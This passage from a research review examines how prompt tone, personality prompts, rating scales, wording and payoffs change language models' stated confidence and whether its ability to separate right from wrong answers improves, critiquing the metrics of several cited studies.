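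The other prompts fit this explanation. On object counting, the three milder instructions moved GPT-3.5's mean confidence by at most 0.13 points and AUROC by at most 0.4. Zhou and colleagues also tested asking for confidence before the answer instead of after it, without requesting caution. Across the seven benchmarks, this lowered mean confidence by 17.8 points and raised AUROC by 4.8, close to the effects of the very cautious prompt. But on object counting, confidence fell by only 0.11 points, and AUROC again barely changed.

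The very cautious instruction may have only raised the threshold for writing "100%" into the range where the model's evidence varied. With reports this coarse, a threshold shift alone can raise AUROC.

Better monitoring would mean that the instruction gave the model new evidence about its errors, perhaps by making it count again. The prompts behind the table asked for only an answer and a number, which left little room for a visible second count. Better monitoring would probably also have shown up on law or sports questions, where confidence fell about as far. The instruction may still have helped with counting alone.

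Moving confidence reports below 100% doesn't guarantee better discrimination, however. On arithmetic, confidence fell further than on counting, but AUROC rose by less than four points. Discrimination improves only if the model has some evidence about which answers are correct and the new numbers reflect it. Counting may be a favourable case because a long list is visibly harder to count than a short one.

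The answers did change between prompts. With step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote over the five prompts raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on object counting from 58.1% to 63.8%, which could not have happened if all five had produced the same answers. On date questions, the plain cautious prompt lowered ECE by 5.2 points but lowered mean confidence by only 1.2, so accuracy probably rose by about four points.

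But changed answers can't explain the jump by themselves, because AUROC would have stayed at 0.5 if the model had also reported 100% confidence in every new answer. New answers could have changed the size of the jump only if the reports also varied.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the reports were no longer stuck at 100%. A direct test would keep the answers fixed and measure P(True) under the neutral prompt. If P(True) separated correct counts from incorrect ones with an AUROC near 0.79 there too, the instruction would only have made the reports reflect evidence already present in the model.

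An instruction to sound cautious or confident can improve a model's confidence reports less when its neutral reports are already graded. Claude Sonnet 5 reached an AUROC of 0.937 on trivia when Meyer and colleagues asked for its confidence without such an instruction, so the jump on object counting is a poor guide to what a cautious prompt would do for that model.

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

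The SteerConf prompts tell the model what kind of numbers to write. Zhang and colleagues instead preceded the task with remarks that gave no such instruction. Some criticized the model's earlier answers or its grasp of logic, some called it a genius, and others were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Another variant asked the model to make its confidence reflect the probabilities in its final layer.

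They tested these variants with three of their 30 models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B) on eight classification tasks. The table shows the average stated confidence and its correlation with token-probability confidence.

| Text added to the prompt | Mean confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
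| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to reflect internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark reliably raised confidence and weakened the correlation. The request to reflect internal probabilities had no reliable effect on either. (Its result doesn't establish that such a request does nothing, because a small effect could go undetected.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tone of a prompt can inflate confidence. But irrelevant remarks raised confidence slightly more than criticism did, and more than half as much as approval did, so much of the effect may come from putting any extra text in front of the examples. Approval raised confidence only about 0.15 points more than irrelevant remarks did on the ten-point scale. The three models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions as chat models have, so chat models may react differently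 to praise or to a request about probabilities.

The weaker correlation doesn't show that discrimination fell, because token probability is another confidence score and can be high on a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives high token probabilities to a popular misconception, and a new prompt leads it to state low confidence in that answer. The correlation between the two scores would fall, but its stated confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones better than before.

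The opposite mismatch occurs in the paper's data. On a task about humorous edits of names, accuracy was fairly low but the two scores were strongly associated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both scores may depend on how familiar a name looks, even when the model picks the wrong option.

A ceiling could also explain part of the weaker correlation. If more of the stated numbers are close to 10, they vary less, and the paper finds that less varied numbers tend to correlate less with token probability. A general rise in confidence could then weaken the correlation without a loss of evidence about which answers are right.

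Settling the question requires comparing each stated confidence with whether the answer was right. The published results for these remarks contain only averages and correlations, which are not enough to calculate AUROC. But the models, code and exact question sets are openly available, so anyone could rerun the prompts and calculate it, ideally with the answers held fixed.

### Personality prompts

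A prompt can also change confidence by giving the model a personality. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-v3 and two sizes of Llama 3) to rate a document's relevance to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, then rate their confidence in that judgment from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated this with ten personalities, high and low versions of five standard traits, and without any personality.

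The low-conscientiousness prompt had the clearest effect. It describes a relaxed person who dislikes schedules and puts things off, and it doesn't mention confidence. Compared with no personality, it lowered average confidence in wrong judgments in all 24 combinations of model, prompt format and dataset, and it tended to lower confidence in right ones too. High neuroticism had a similar effect on every model except DeepSeek-v3. High conscientiousness kept confidence in right judgments high but was less effective at limiting confidence in wrong ones.

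Chen and colleagues summarize the balance with a score called HMR, the harmonic mean of the average confidence in right judgments and one minus the average confidence in wrong ones. Low conscientiousness also improved HMR in all 24 cases, which the paper counts as better calibration overall.

A pure criterion shift can also improve this score a lot. Suppose a model's average confidence is 90% in right judgments and 85% in wrong ones, which gives an HMR of 0.26. If it now lowers every report by 30 points, the averages become 60% and 55%, and HMR rises to 0.51. The order of the reports is the same, so AUROC doesn't change. The score improves only because the two quantities being averaged are closer together. The 24 improvements could therefore come from a personality that lowers every number without giving users any new information about which judgments to check.

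The judgments themselves also changed with the personality. Without step-by-step reasoning, high neuroticism raised the smaller Llama model's agreement with human raters on one dataset from 0.064 to 0.139, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With step-by-step reasoning, low agreeableness raised DeepSeek-v3's kappa on another dataset from 0.275 to 0.308. So the set of right and wrong judgments differs between personalities.

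Chen and colleagues suggest that low agreeableness makes the model stricter about calling a document relevant and so improves its discrimination. But a stricter threshold is a type-1 criterion shift, and if the model was too generous before, that shift alone can increase its agreement with people.

The confidence values seem to have carried some information. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the human labels from the judgments and confidence values of all 11 versions of a model. When the models didn't reason step by step, removing the confidence values lowered kappa from 0.364 to 0.321 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.376 to 0.363 for DeepSeek-v3. This doesn't show that any one personality made confidence more informative, because the classifier used all 11 versions together.

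### Asking for honest hedging

Telling a model to match its wording to its uncertainty seems more likely to improve discrimination than telling it to be modest. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested many such prompts, but it compared the wording of each response with the model's consistency, not with whether the response was correct.

For each claim in a response, another language model scored how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The researchers then drew 20 more responses to the same question and measured how many supported the claim. A response scores

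F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

The final score, cMFG, averages F so that every level of consistency counts equally. A model that repeats the same mistake in all 20 samples scores well if it states the mistake without hedging, so cMFG can rise even if the model gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Without an instruction about uncertainty, sixteen models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised these averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the best request was used for each dataset. The exact wording of the requests mattered little. Prompts that gave the model personality traits had mixed effects. Compared with a simple request, they lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.58 to 0.62.

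The MetaFaith prompts describe the model as an agent that is good at recognizing its own uncertainty, and the most successful version adds examples of hedging phrases. On a set of questions about lesser-known facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with this version. With the examples but not the description, it scored between 0.68 and 0.69. Across the four models in this comparison, the examples alone produced about half to three quarters of the gain. Models that had answered almost everything decisively may mainly have needed more ways to express doubt.

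A model can score even 0.75 without hedging more on the claims it answers less consistently. Suppose it words every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5. If consistency is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between decisiveness and consistency is 0.25, and the score is 0.75. A model that is always fully decisive scores 0.5. In principle, a uniform move towards hedging could therefore produce the whole improvement from 0.5 to 0.75.

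The MetaFaith prompts probably did more than make the model hedge uniformly. Human judges preferred the resulting responses to those from a simple request 83% of the time, which would be unlikely if the prompts had only added uniform hedging. But this preference does not measure discrimination. To measure that, an evaluator would need to report the correlation between decisiveness and consistency under each prompt, and the AUROC of decisiveness against correctness.

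### Suggestions may affect wrong answers more

A prompt causes a pure criterion shift only if it affects confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give a reason to doubt that every prompt does this. They propose that when a model has little information about a topic, merely presenting a claim can raise its confidence in that claim, an effect they call suggestibility. Such a model might assign 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

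To test this, researchers had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 trivia questions and generate competing answers to each. They then asked the model whether each candidate was correct, one at a time, and added up the P(True) values, adjusting for candidates that overlapped. If only one candidate can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The total had a higher mean and median on questions the model had answered wrongly than on questions it had answered correctly.

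The pattern did not hold for many of the wrong answers, where the total was close to zero, meaning that the model rated none of its candidates as convincing. The comparison also treats wrong answers as a sign that the model lacks knowledge, although a model can answer correctly by luck.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the total to correct the confidence in the original answer. If the total is above 1, they divide by it. Because the total differs between questions, this can reorder the answers and so change AUROC, unlike the relabelling in ordinary recalibration. It also helps with ties at the top of the scale. With uncorrected P(True), no cutoff could accept a useful share of right answers without also accepting 24% of the wrong ones. (Their full method then averages the corrected confidence with a measure of how often the model gives the same answer.)

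This experiment varied the claim in the prompt but not its tone. If praise or a confident instruction works similarly, it would raise confidence most on the answers the model has the least information about. Confidence would then rise more for wrong answers than for right ones, so discrimination would fall as overall confidence rose. An experiment could test this by holding the answers fixed and comparing how much confidence rises for right and wrong answers.

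### Results of the tone studies

The table lists the tone experiments together with the suggestibility study. Only Zhou and colleagues measured how each instruction changed AUROC against correctness.

| Study | Manipulation | Change in level | Change in discrimination | Were the answers held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Very cautious instruction | Mean confidence fell by 20 points | AUROC rose by 6 points on average: 29 on object counting, but less than 2 either way on four of seven benchmarks | No |
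| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Cautious, confident and very confident instructions | Between −1 and +2 points | Average AUROC rose by 0.3 to 2 points | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, three base models | Criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks | Rose by 2 to 4 points out of 100 | Unknown; correlation with token probability fell | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, three base models | Request to reflect internal probabilities | No reliable change | Unknown; no reliable change in correlation with token probability | No |
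| Chen and colleagues, five models | Low conscientiousness, the clearest of ten personalities | Confidence in wrong judgments fell in all 24 cases, usually with some loss on right ones | Unknown; HMR rose, but a pure criterion shift can do that | No |
| Liu, Yona and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | Descriptions of self-awareness with examples of hedging | Not reported separately | Unknown; wording matched the model's own consistency better | No |
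| Wang and Stengel-Eskin, Qwen3-8B | Competing answers shown one at a time (no change of tone) | Total confidence was higher on questions the model got wrong | Not compared between prompts | The candidates were fixed, but there was only one rating prompt |

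## Does the rating scale or the wording of the question change discrimination?

A model's stated confidence also changes when the prompt changes the rating scale or the wording of the request, even if it doesn't ask for more or less caution. It is much less clear whether discrimination changes too. In the largest experiment on scales, measured discrimination was better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, but a shifted cutoff could produce the same result. The studies of wording mostly measured how high and how stable confidence was, rather than discrimination.

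### Models use only a few of the numbers on a scale

In *Rescaling Confidence*, Dai (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on 3,136 questions. The questions came from MMLU (four-option knowledge questions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions). Each model gave an answer and a whole-number confidence in the same reply.

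On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and Gemini gave 100 for 68%. Round numbers were also overrepresented on other scales. On MMLU with a 0–20 scale, 61% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five, although only 5 of the 21 possible values are.

Such clustering can also affect how confidence methods compare. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on a sentiment task, and that more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. The paper scored several methods by how much accuracy improves as a system rejects its least confident answers. With so few values, the curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected has wide gaps between its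 points. One method, which measures how often repeated answers agree, ranked best or worst depending on whether the points were joined with steps or straight lines.

### M-ratios on different scales

Dai compared 13 scales, using the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by type-1 d′) as the main measure of discrimination. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks for five of the scales.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
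|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

All six models did best on the 0–20 scale, but the gain over 0–100 was small. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose by 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.14. For an ideal observer at that level of meta-d′, this rise corresponds to an AUROC increase of only about 0.01.

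Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered every model's M-ratio substantially. Irregular ranges also lowered M-ratios. GPT-5.2's M-ratio was 0.85 on the 0–73 scale and 0.90 on the 0–97 scale. On the 3–38 scale, between 9% and 21% of reports fell clearly outside the permitted range, so some of the decline may come from models not following the instruction.

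A further check on MMLU varied the rest of the prompt. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2 had an M-ratio of 0.94 with the standard prompt, 0.93 when the prompt gave it the persona of a calibrated forecaster, and 0.91 when the prompt swapped the meanings of the two ends of the scale. The M-ratio was 0.03 higher on the 0–20 scale with each prompt. The persona made almost no difference to the M-ratio, but it could have changed the general level of confidence, which isn't reported for this check.

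### How a fixed cutoff can imitate a change in sensitivity

MMLU has four options and GSM8K has open numerical answers, so neither has the two-way choices that the M-ratio requires. Dai describes d′ as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers and defines no separate type-1 hits and false alarms. If that description is literal, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Cacioli withdrew his M-ratios because of this problem.

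The d′ used in the ratio appears to change with the scale. Dividing Llama-4-Scout's published meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives a d′ of 2.00 on the 0–100 scale, 1.87 on 0–20 and 1.80 on 0–5. Its accuracy barely changed (72.0%, 72.6% and 72.4%), so a d′ based on the answers alone should have stayed about the same. From the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale, Scout's M-ratio rose by 9%, mostly because d′ fell. Its meta-d′ rose by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55.

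Meta-d′ has a problem of its own. To calculate it, Dai converts every report to a position between 0 and 1 on its scale and counts positions above 0.9 as high confidence. (A second version uses 0.95, but the tables give one set of results without naming the cutoff.) The cutoff of 0.9 admits different reports on each scale:

| Scale | Reports that count as high confidence |
|---|---|
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 |
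| 0–20 | 19 and 20 |
| 0–10 | 10 only |
| 0–5 | 5 only |
| 40–100 | 95 to 100 |
| 60–100 | 97 to 100 |

A report of 95 counts as high on the 0–100 scale but low on the 60–100 scale. If GPT-5.2 gave the same numbers on both scales, 42% of its answers would switch from high confidence to low.

To see what this could do to the measures, suppose that a model uses only three numbers and ignores the change of scale.

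| Report | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 25% |
| 95 | 45% | 35% |
| 90 | 15% | 40% |

The model gave each answer the same number on both scales, so its AUROC is 0.64 on both. On the 0–100 scale, 100 and 95 both count as high, which gives a hit rate of 0.85, a false-alarm rate of 0.60 and a type-2 d′ of 0.78. On the 60–100 scale, only 100 counts as high, and these values fall to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.42. If we fit each pair of rates with an ideal observer that has no preference between two possible answers, meta-d′ is about 1.5 on the first scale and 0.65 on the second.

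This happens because d′ assumes the reports come from two normal curves of equal width, meta-d′ assumes they come from an ideal observer, and neither assumption holds here. Real reports that cluster on three or four numbers are unlikely to fit either model well enough to rule out an error like this, especially when the claimed gain is as small as 0.08.

AUROC calculated from the uncut reports would avoid the cutoff problem, but Dai gives it only for the 0–100 scale, and even those values are doubtful. On MMLU, Gemini reported 100 for 66% of its answers and got 83% of them right, compared with 82% of all its answers. Even if its other reports ranked the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.59. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, yet the paper gives an average of 0.79, so at least one of these published figures must be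 wrong.

### Where the scale probably does change resolution

The fall on the 60–100 scale doesn't depend entirely on the cutoff. Dai also found that the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4% of the 0–100 scale (about 12 points) and 7.2% of the 60–100 scale (about 3 points). For Qwen3-30B, they covered about 8 points and 1 point. Since the reports are whole numbers, nearly all of Qwen3-30B's reports on the narrower scale must have been one or two neighbouring values. That would produce many more ties between right and wrong answers, so report resolution probably fell.

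The 0–20 scale may have had the opposite effect. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's reports had an entropy of 2.85 bits on this scale, equivalent to about seven equally common values. The published figure for the 0–100 scale is 1.48 bits, equivalent to fewer than three. The 1.48-bit figure is too low, because the published shares of GPT-5.2's most common values imply at least 1.9 bits, but the difference between the scales is in the same direction. Using more values could separate answers that would otherwise be tied, as in the earlier example with three levels of evidence.

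However, a meta-d′ calculated from one cutoff can't reflect this benefit, because it depends only on which answers fall above the cutoff. A model that used seven values would get the same result as one that used two if the same answers fell above it. The 0–20 scale may well improve discrimination through better resolution, but the higher M-ratios are poor evidence that it does. A direct test would keep the answers fixed, ask for confidence on both scales, and compare AUROC and the number of values used. In this experiment, the models answered the questions again for each scale. Their accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but the answers may still have differed.

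### Different wordings for the same answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) came closer to that design. They collected answers from nine models on four sets of open questions, then asked for confidence in the same answers with seven prompts. Three prompts asked for a probability on different scales, two replaced the word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered a list of phrases such as "Highly Likely".

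The standard deviation of each answer's seven confidence values, put on a common scale, averaged about 10 percentage points. The average was 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 25 for OLMo-7B, a small open model. Random numbers gave 27 points, so OLMo-7B's confidence was almost as unstable as if it had been picked at random. Even GPT-4o's confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95%.

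This standard deviation reflects both general shifts in confidence and changes in how the answers are ranked. Because "Almost Certain" was converted to 95%, a model that chose it where it would otherwise write 100% would appear less stable, even if it ranked its answers identically. The "certainty" prompt may add to the variation, because its printed text asks for a number from 0 to 10 although the design describes a 0–1 scale.

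Correlations between prompts help separate criterion shifts from changes in discrimination. Xia and colleagues found that confidence values were more closely correlated when only the scale or the key word changed than when the prompt asked for phrases. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had particular trouble when the phrases were lettered options. Changing the scale or key word therefore looks more like relabelling, while asking for phrases seems to change the order of the answers more, especially in small models. Showing whether the new order is worse would require an AUROC for each wording, but the study reports only one per model.

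Stable confidence can also be uninformative. OLMo-32B's confidence varied by only 7.5 points between wordings, but its AUROC was 0.51, almost exactly chance. OLMo-7B had a higher AUROC, 0.61, even though its confidence varied by 25 points.

Xia and colleagues also varied the answer while keeping the confidence prompt the same. Among answers with the same meaning, stated confidence varied by less than one point on average. Kim and Kang found a larger effect, with a more standard form of a correct answer raising confidence by 11 points. Xia and colleagues' test was milder, because the model had generated the equivalent answers itself and many were identical or differed only in punctuation.

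Stated confidence also changed little when the meaning of the answer changed. Answers with different meanings differed in confidence by only 6.5 points more than equivalent answers did, compared with 9.1 points for random numbers. When asked about the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral stated between 85% and 95% confidence in several incompatible answers, including drama and reggae. Confidence that depends on the question but hardly on the answer can still have an AUROC above 0.5, because it can be lower on hard questions, but it is of little use for choosing between two answers to the same question.

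### Changing the prompt that asks the question

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) varied the question prompt instead. It tested 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five versions of each prompt, including a paraphrase, a different order of instructions, worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Its results on stated confidence come from five of these models, which gave their confidence in a follow-up message.

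On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions, all five models were overconfident by 60 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also repeated the test, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal between 0 and 1.

| Model | Overconfidence, decimal | Overconfidence, percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 points | 32 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 61 points | 70 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 points | 77 points |
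| Mistral-7B | 71 points | 70 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67 points | 65 points |

Llama's large drop is the least reliable result in the table. Its decimal figure averages three versions of the question prompt, but its percentage figure uses only one because the other two often failed to produce a readable percentage. For the remaining models, switching between decimals and percentages changed overconfidence by at most nine points. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured calibration but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether either format was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

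Missing confidence reports make it harder to compare discrimination across prompts. On a sentiment task, Mistral gave a readable decimal for only 0.2% of its answers under a simple paraphrase of the question prompt. Asking for a percentage raised the readable share to 32%, and other versions of the question prompt produced readable decimals at least 94% of the time. AUROCs calculated separately for each prompt would then cover different sets of questions. An evaluator should include only questions with readable confidence under both prompts and report how many remain.

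The prompt can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, asking for reasoning appeared to cut average accuracy from 80% to 14%. The scorer read only the first character of each reply, which was usually the start of a word such as "Let" instead of the letter of an option. When the researchers made the models end the same replies with a single letter, average accuracy was 81%. Under the faulty scoring, most of the answers marked wrong would have been right, so any change in d′ or AUROC would have been meaningless.

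### Unrelated text before the problem

Text unrelated to a problem can also change a model's confidence in its work. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 500 maths problems and removed the last 64 tokens. They then put different text before the problem and asked the model to rate its confidence in the partial solution. The reasoning stayed the same, so new answers can't explain the differences in confidence.

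The table gives the share of partial solutions that received the highest rating. The first two rows use reasoning the model produced without any extra text, and the last row uses reasoning it produced after a long extract from Shakespeare.

| Reasoning and rating scale | No extra text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
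| Produced without extra text, ten phrases | 62% | 68% | 90% | 78% |
| Produced without extra text, 0 to 99 | 86% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Produced after Shakespeare, ten phrases | 41% | 48% | 85% | 64% |

The longest extract raised the share of top ratings by 28 percentage points on the phrase scale but by only about 5 on the numerical scale, because most of the numerical ratings were already 99. The apparent size of a context effect can therefore depend heavily on the rating scale.

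The model nearly always chose one of the two highest ratings, so the scale effectively had two levels. When the ratings were phrases, about 190 of the 500 solutions received less than the top rating with no extra text, and about 48 did after the longest extract. Someone who checked only the solutions below the top rating would therefore check far fewer after the longest extract, but we don't know whether they would also miss more errors, because Rodionov and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with correctness. The model may have lowered its threshold for "Almost certain", or the extra text may have changed its evidence about the solution.

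The same context also made the model less likely to continue checking its work. When it resumed reasoning from the same point, it finished within 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the long extract and 21% without it. This is consistent with higher confidence, but doesn't show that confidence caused the model to stop.

### Telling lost resolution from noise

A change of scale or wording can reduce discrimination by merging different levels of evidence into one number, or by raising confidence on some questions and lowering it on others. Comparing pairs of answers under both prompts helps to distinguish these effects. If a model gives one answer higher confidence than another under the first prompt but equal confidence under the second, the second prompt has merged levels that the first kept separate. If the order reverses, the second prompt has changed how the model ranks the answers. If the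 change only relabels the confidence levels, every pair keeps its order and no new ties appear.

Reports on the 60–100 scale fall in a narrow range, and ratings cluster at the top after a long extract from Shakespeare. Both patterns suggest lost resolution. The weaker correlations with phrase prompts in small models look more like item-to-item noise, although coarse phrases could also weaken them. None of these studies publishes the counts of ties and reversals needed to distinguish lost resolution from noise.

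A wording that moves the threshold by a random amount on each question can lower discrimination even if average confidence stays the same. If these shifts have a standard deviation of σ, measured in units of the spread of the evidence, they add to the variance of both distributions, and d′ falls to d′/√(1 + σ²). If σ is 1, a d′ of 1.03 falls to 0.73. Averaging the confidence from seven wordings with independent noise would bring it back to 0.96. But averaging can't separate two answers that receive the same number under every wording.

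## Do models change their threshold when mistakes are made more costly?

The penalty for a mistake determines how much evidence a model should require before it commits to an answer, while a request to sound cautious leaves that threshold unspecified. Psychologists have therefore long used rewards and penalties to move a criterion. Language models respond to some warnings about risk, but in the most direct tests they hardly ever declined to answer, however large the penalty for a wrong answer.

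### What payoffs should change

In *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020) asked ten people whether a striped patch tilted left or right, and whether their confidence in that answer was high or low. In some sessions, a correct "left" earned 4 points, a correct "right" earned 2, and errors earned nothing. If both tilts are equally common, an observer earns the most by moving the type-1 criterion away from the midpoint by

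k = ln(reward for "left" / reward for "right") / d′

"Left" is the better choice whenever its probability is above one third, since 4 × ⅓ equals 2 × ⅔. The researchers set the difficulty so that d′ was about 1, which makes the best threshold shift about ln 2, or 0.69 standard deviations.

An observer who answers "left" at that point should be only about 33% confident in the answer. The payoff changes which answer is worth giving, but not how likely that answer is to be right. Locke and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who should report a possible tumour more readily if missing it would be deadly, but should not be more confident that it is there. A history of smoking should affect both the diagnosis and the radiologist's confidence in it, because smoking makes cancer more likely.

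None of the ten people fully followed this rule. Most either let the payoffs shift their confidence along with their answers, or kept the same confidence thresholds even when one tilt was three times as common as the other. (Three of the ten were authors of the paper, so the sample says little about how common each pattern is.)

By the same rule, a penalty for mistakes should change what a language model answers, or whether it answers, but not the probability it states.

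### Warning a model about one of two answers

Servajean and Servajean tested the first half of this rule with the three two-way tasks from their meta-d′ experiments. In the prompt, they described the first answer as high-risk, described the second as high-risk, or did not mention risk. The table shows the type-1 criterion c, which is higher when the model requires more evidence before giving the second answer.

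| Model | Task | First answer risky | No warning | Second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
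| Mistral | Speech or writing | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | Missing "the" | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5's criterion (c) moved away from the risky answer every time, to below −0.6 in one direction and above 0.6 in the other. Across the three models, 25 of the 27 pairwise differences in c were statistically significant and in the expected direction, though three of those may be too small to matter in practice.

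The formula for the best criterion shows roughly how differently the models reacted. On the sentiment task, GPT-5 and DeepSeek both had a d′ of about 3.24 in the meta-d′ experiments. With that d′, GPT-5's criterion of 0.93 would be ideal if wrongly giving the second answer were about 20 times as bad as wrongly giving the first. DeepSeek's criterion of 0.31 would be ideal if it were less than 3 times as bad.

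The warnings didn't always move only the criterion. Of the 27 comparisons of d′, four showed a clear change:

- GPT-5's d′ differed by 18% on speech or writing, between no warning and a warning about the second answer.
- On the missing-"the" task, its d′ under a warning about the first answer differed by 41% from its d′ with no warning, and by 37% from its d′ with the opposite warning.
- DeepSeek's d′ differed by 13% between the two warnings on speech or writing.

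Unequal widths could produce some of this change, because d′ then varies with the threshold. But if GPT-5's d′ on the missing-"the" task started at 2.84, as in the meta-d′ experiments, a threshold shift this large would change it by only about 12% with a z-ROC slope of 0.78. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so the warning may also have changed how it examined the sentences.

All of these results are about the model's choice of answer. The risk experiments didn't include confidence reports, so they can't show whether a model would wrongly change its stated probability along with its answer.

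### Does a model abstain when it is unsure?

Declining to answer is a kind of low-confidence report. To calculate hit and false-alarm rates from it, an evaluator has to know what the model would have answered. To find this out, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives GPT-4o the same 1,000 four-option questions twice, adding abstention as a fifth option the second time.

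GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right without the option to abstain. With that option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its token-probability confidence from the first round, rescaled to match accuracy, predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and ten more points of confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

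That 77% may not be the model's usual threshold. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, along with the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

The abstentions also separated right answers from wrong ones rather poorly. If the option to abstain left the underlying answers unchanged, GPT-4o kept 300 of its 637 right answers and 134 of its 363 wrong ones. That gives a hit rate of 0.47, a false-alarm rate of 0.37 and a d′ of only about 0.26. The token score had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.8. (The estimate from abstentions is rough, because the model's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions.)

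The researchers also intervened inside Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern of activity associated with high or low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence one. They attribute 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed rule for turning confidence into abstention. These two effects are not fully separated, because the researchers built the pattern, and measured the change in confidence, from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their confidence measure therefore partly reflects the tendency to abstain.

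### Following a stated threshold

In the last phase of the experiment, the prompt included a confidence threshold, T. GPT-4o had to estimate its confidence silently, answer if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise consult an all-knowing model. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

Abstention rose with T, so the instruction worked to some extent. But the fitted rule is far from the stated one. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

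T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, but a model that followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) highlights an even clearer departure from the instruction in the same data. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

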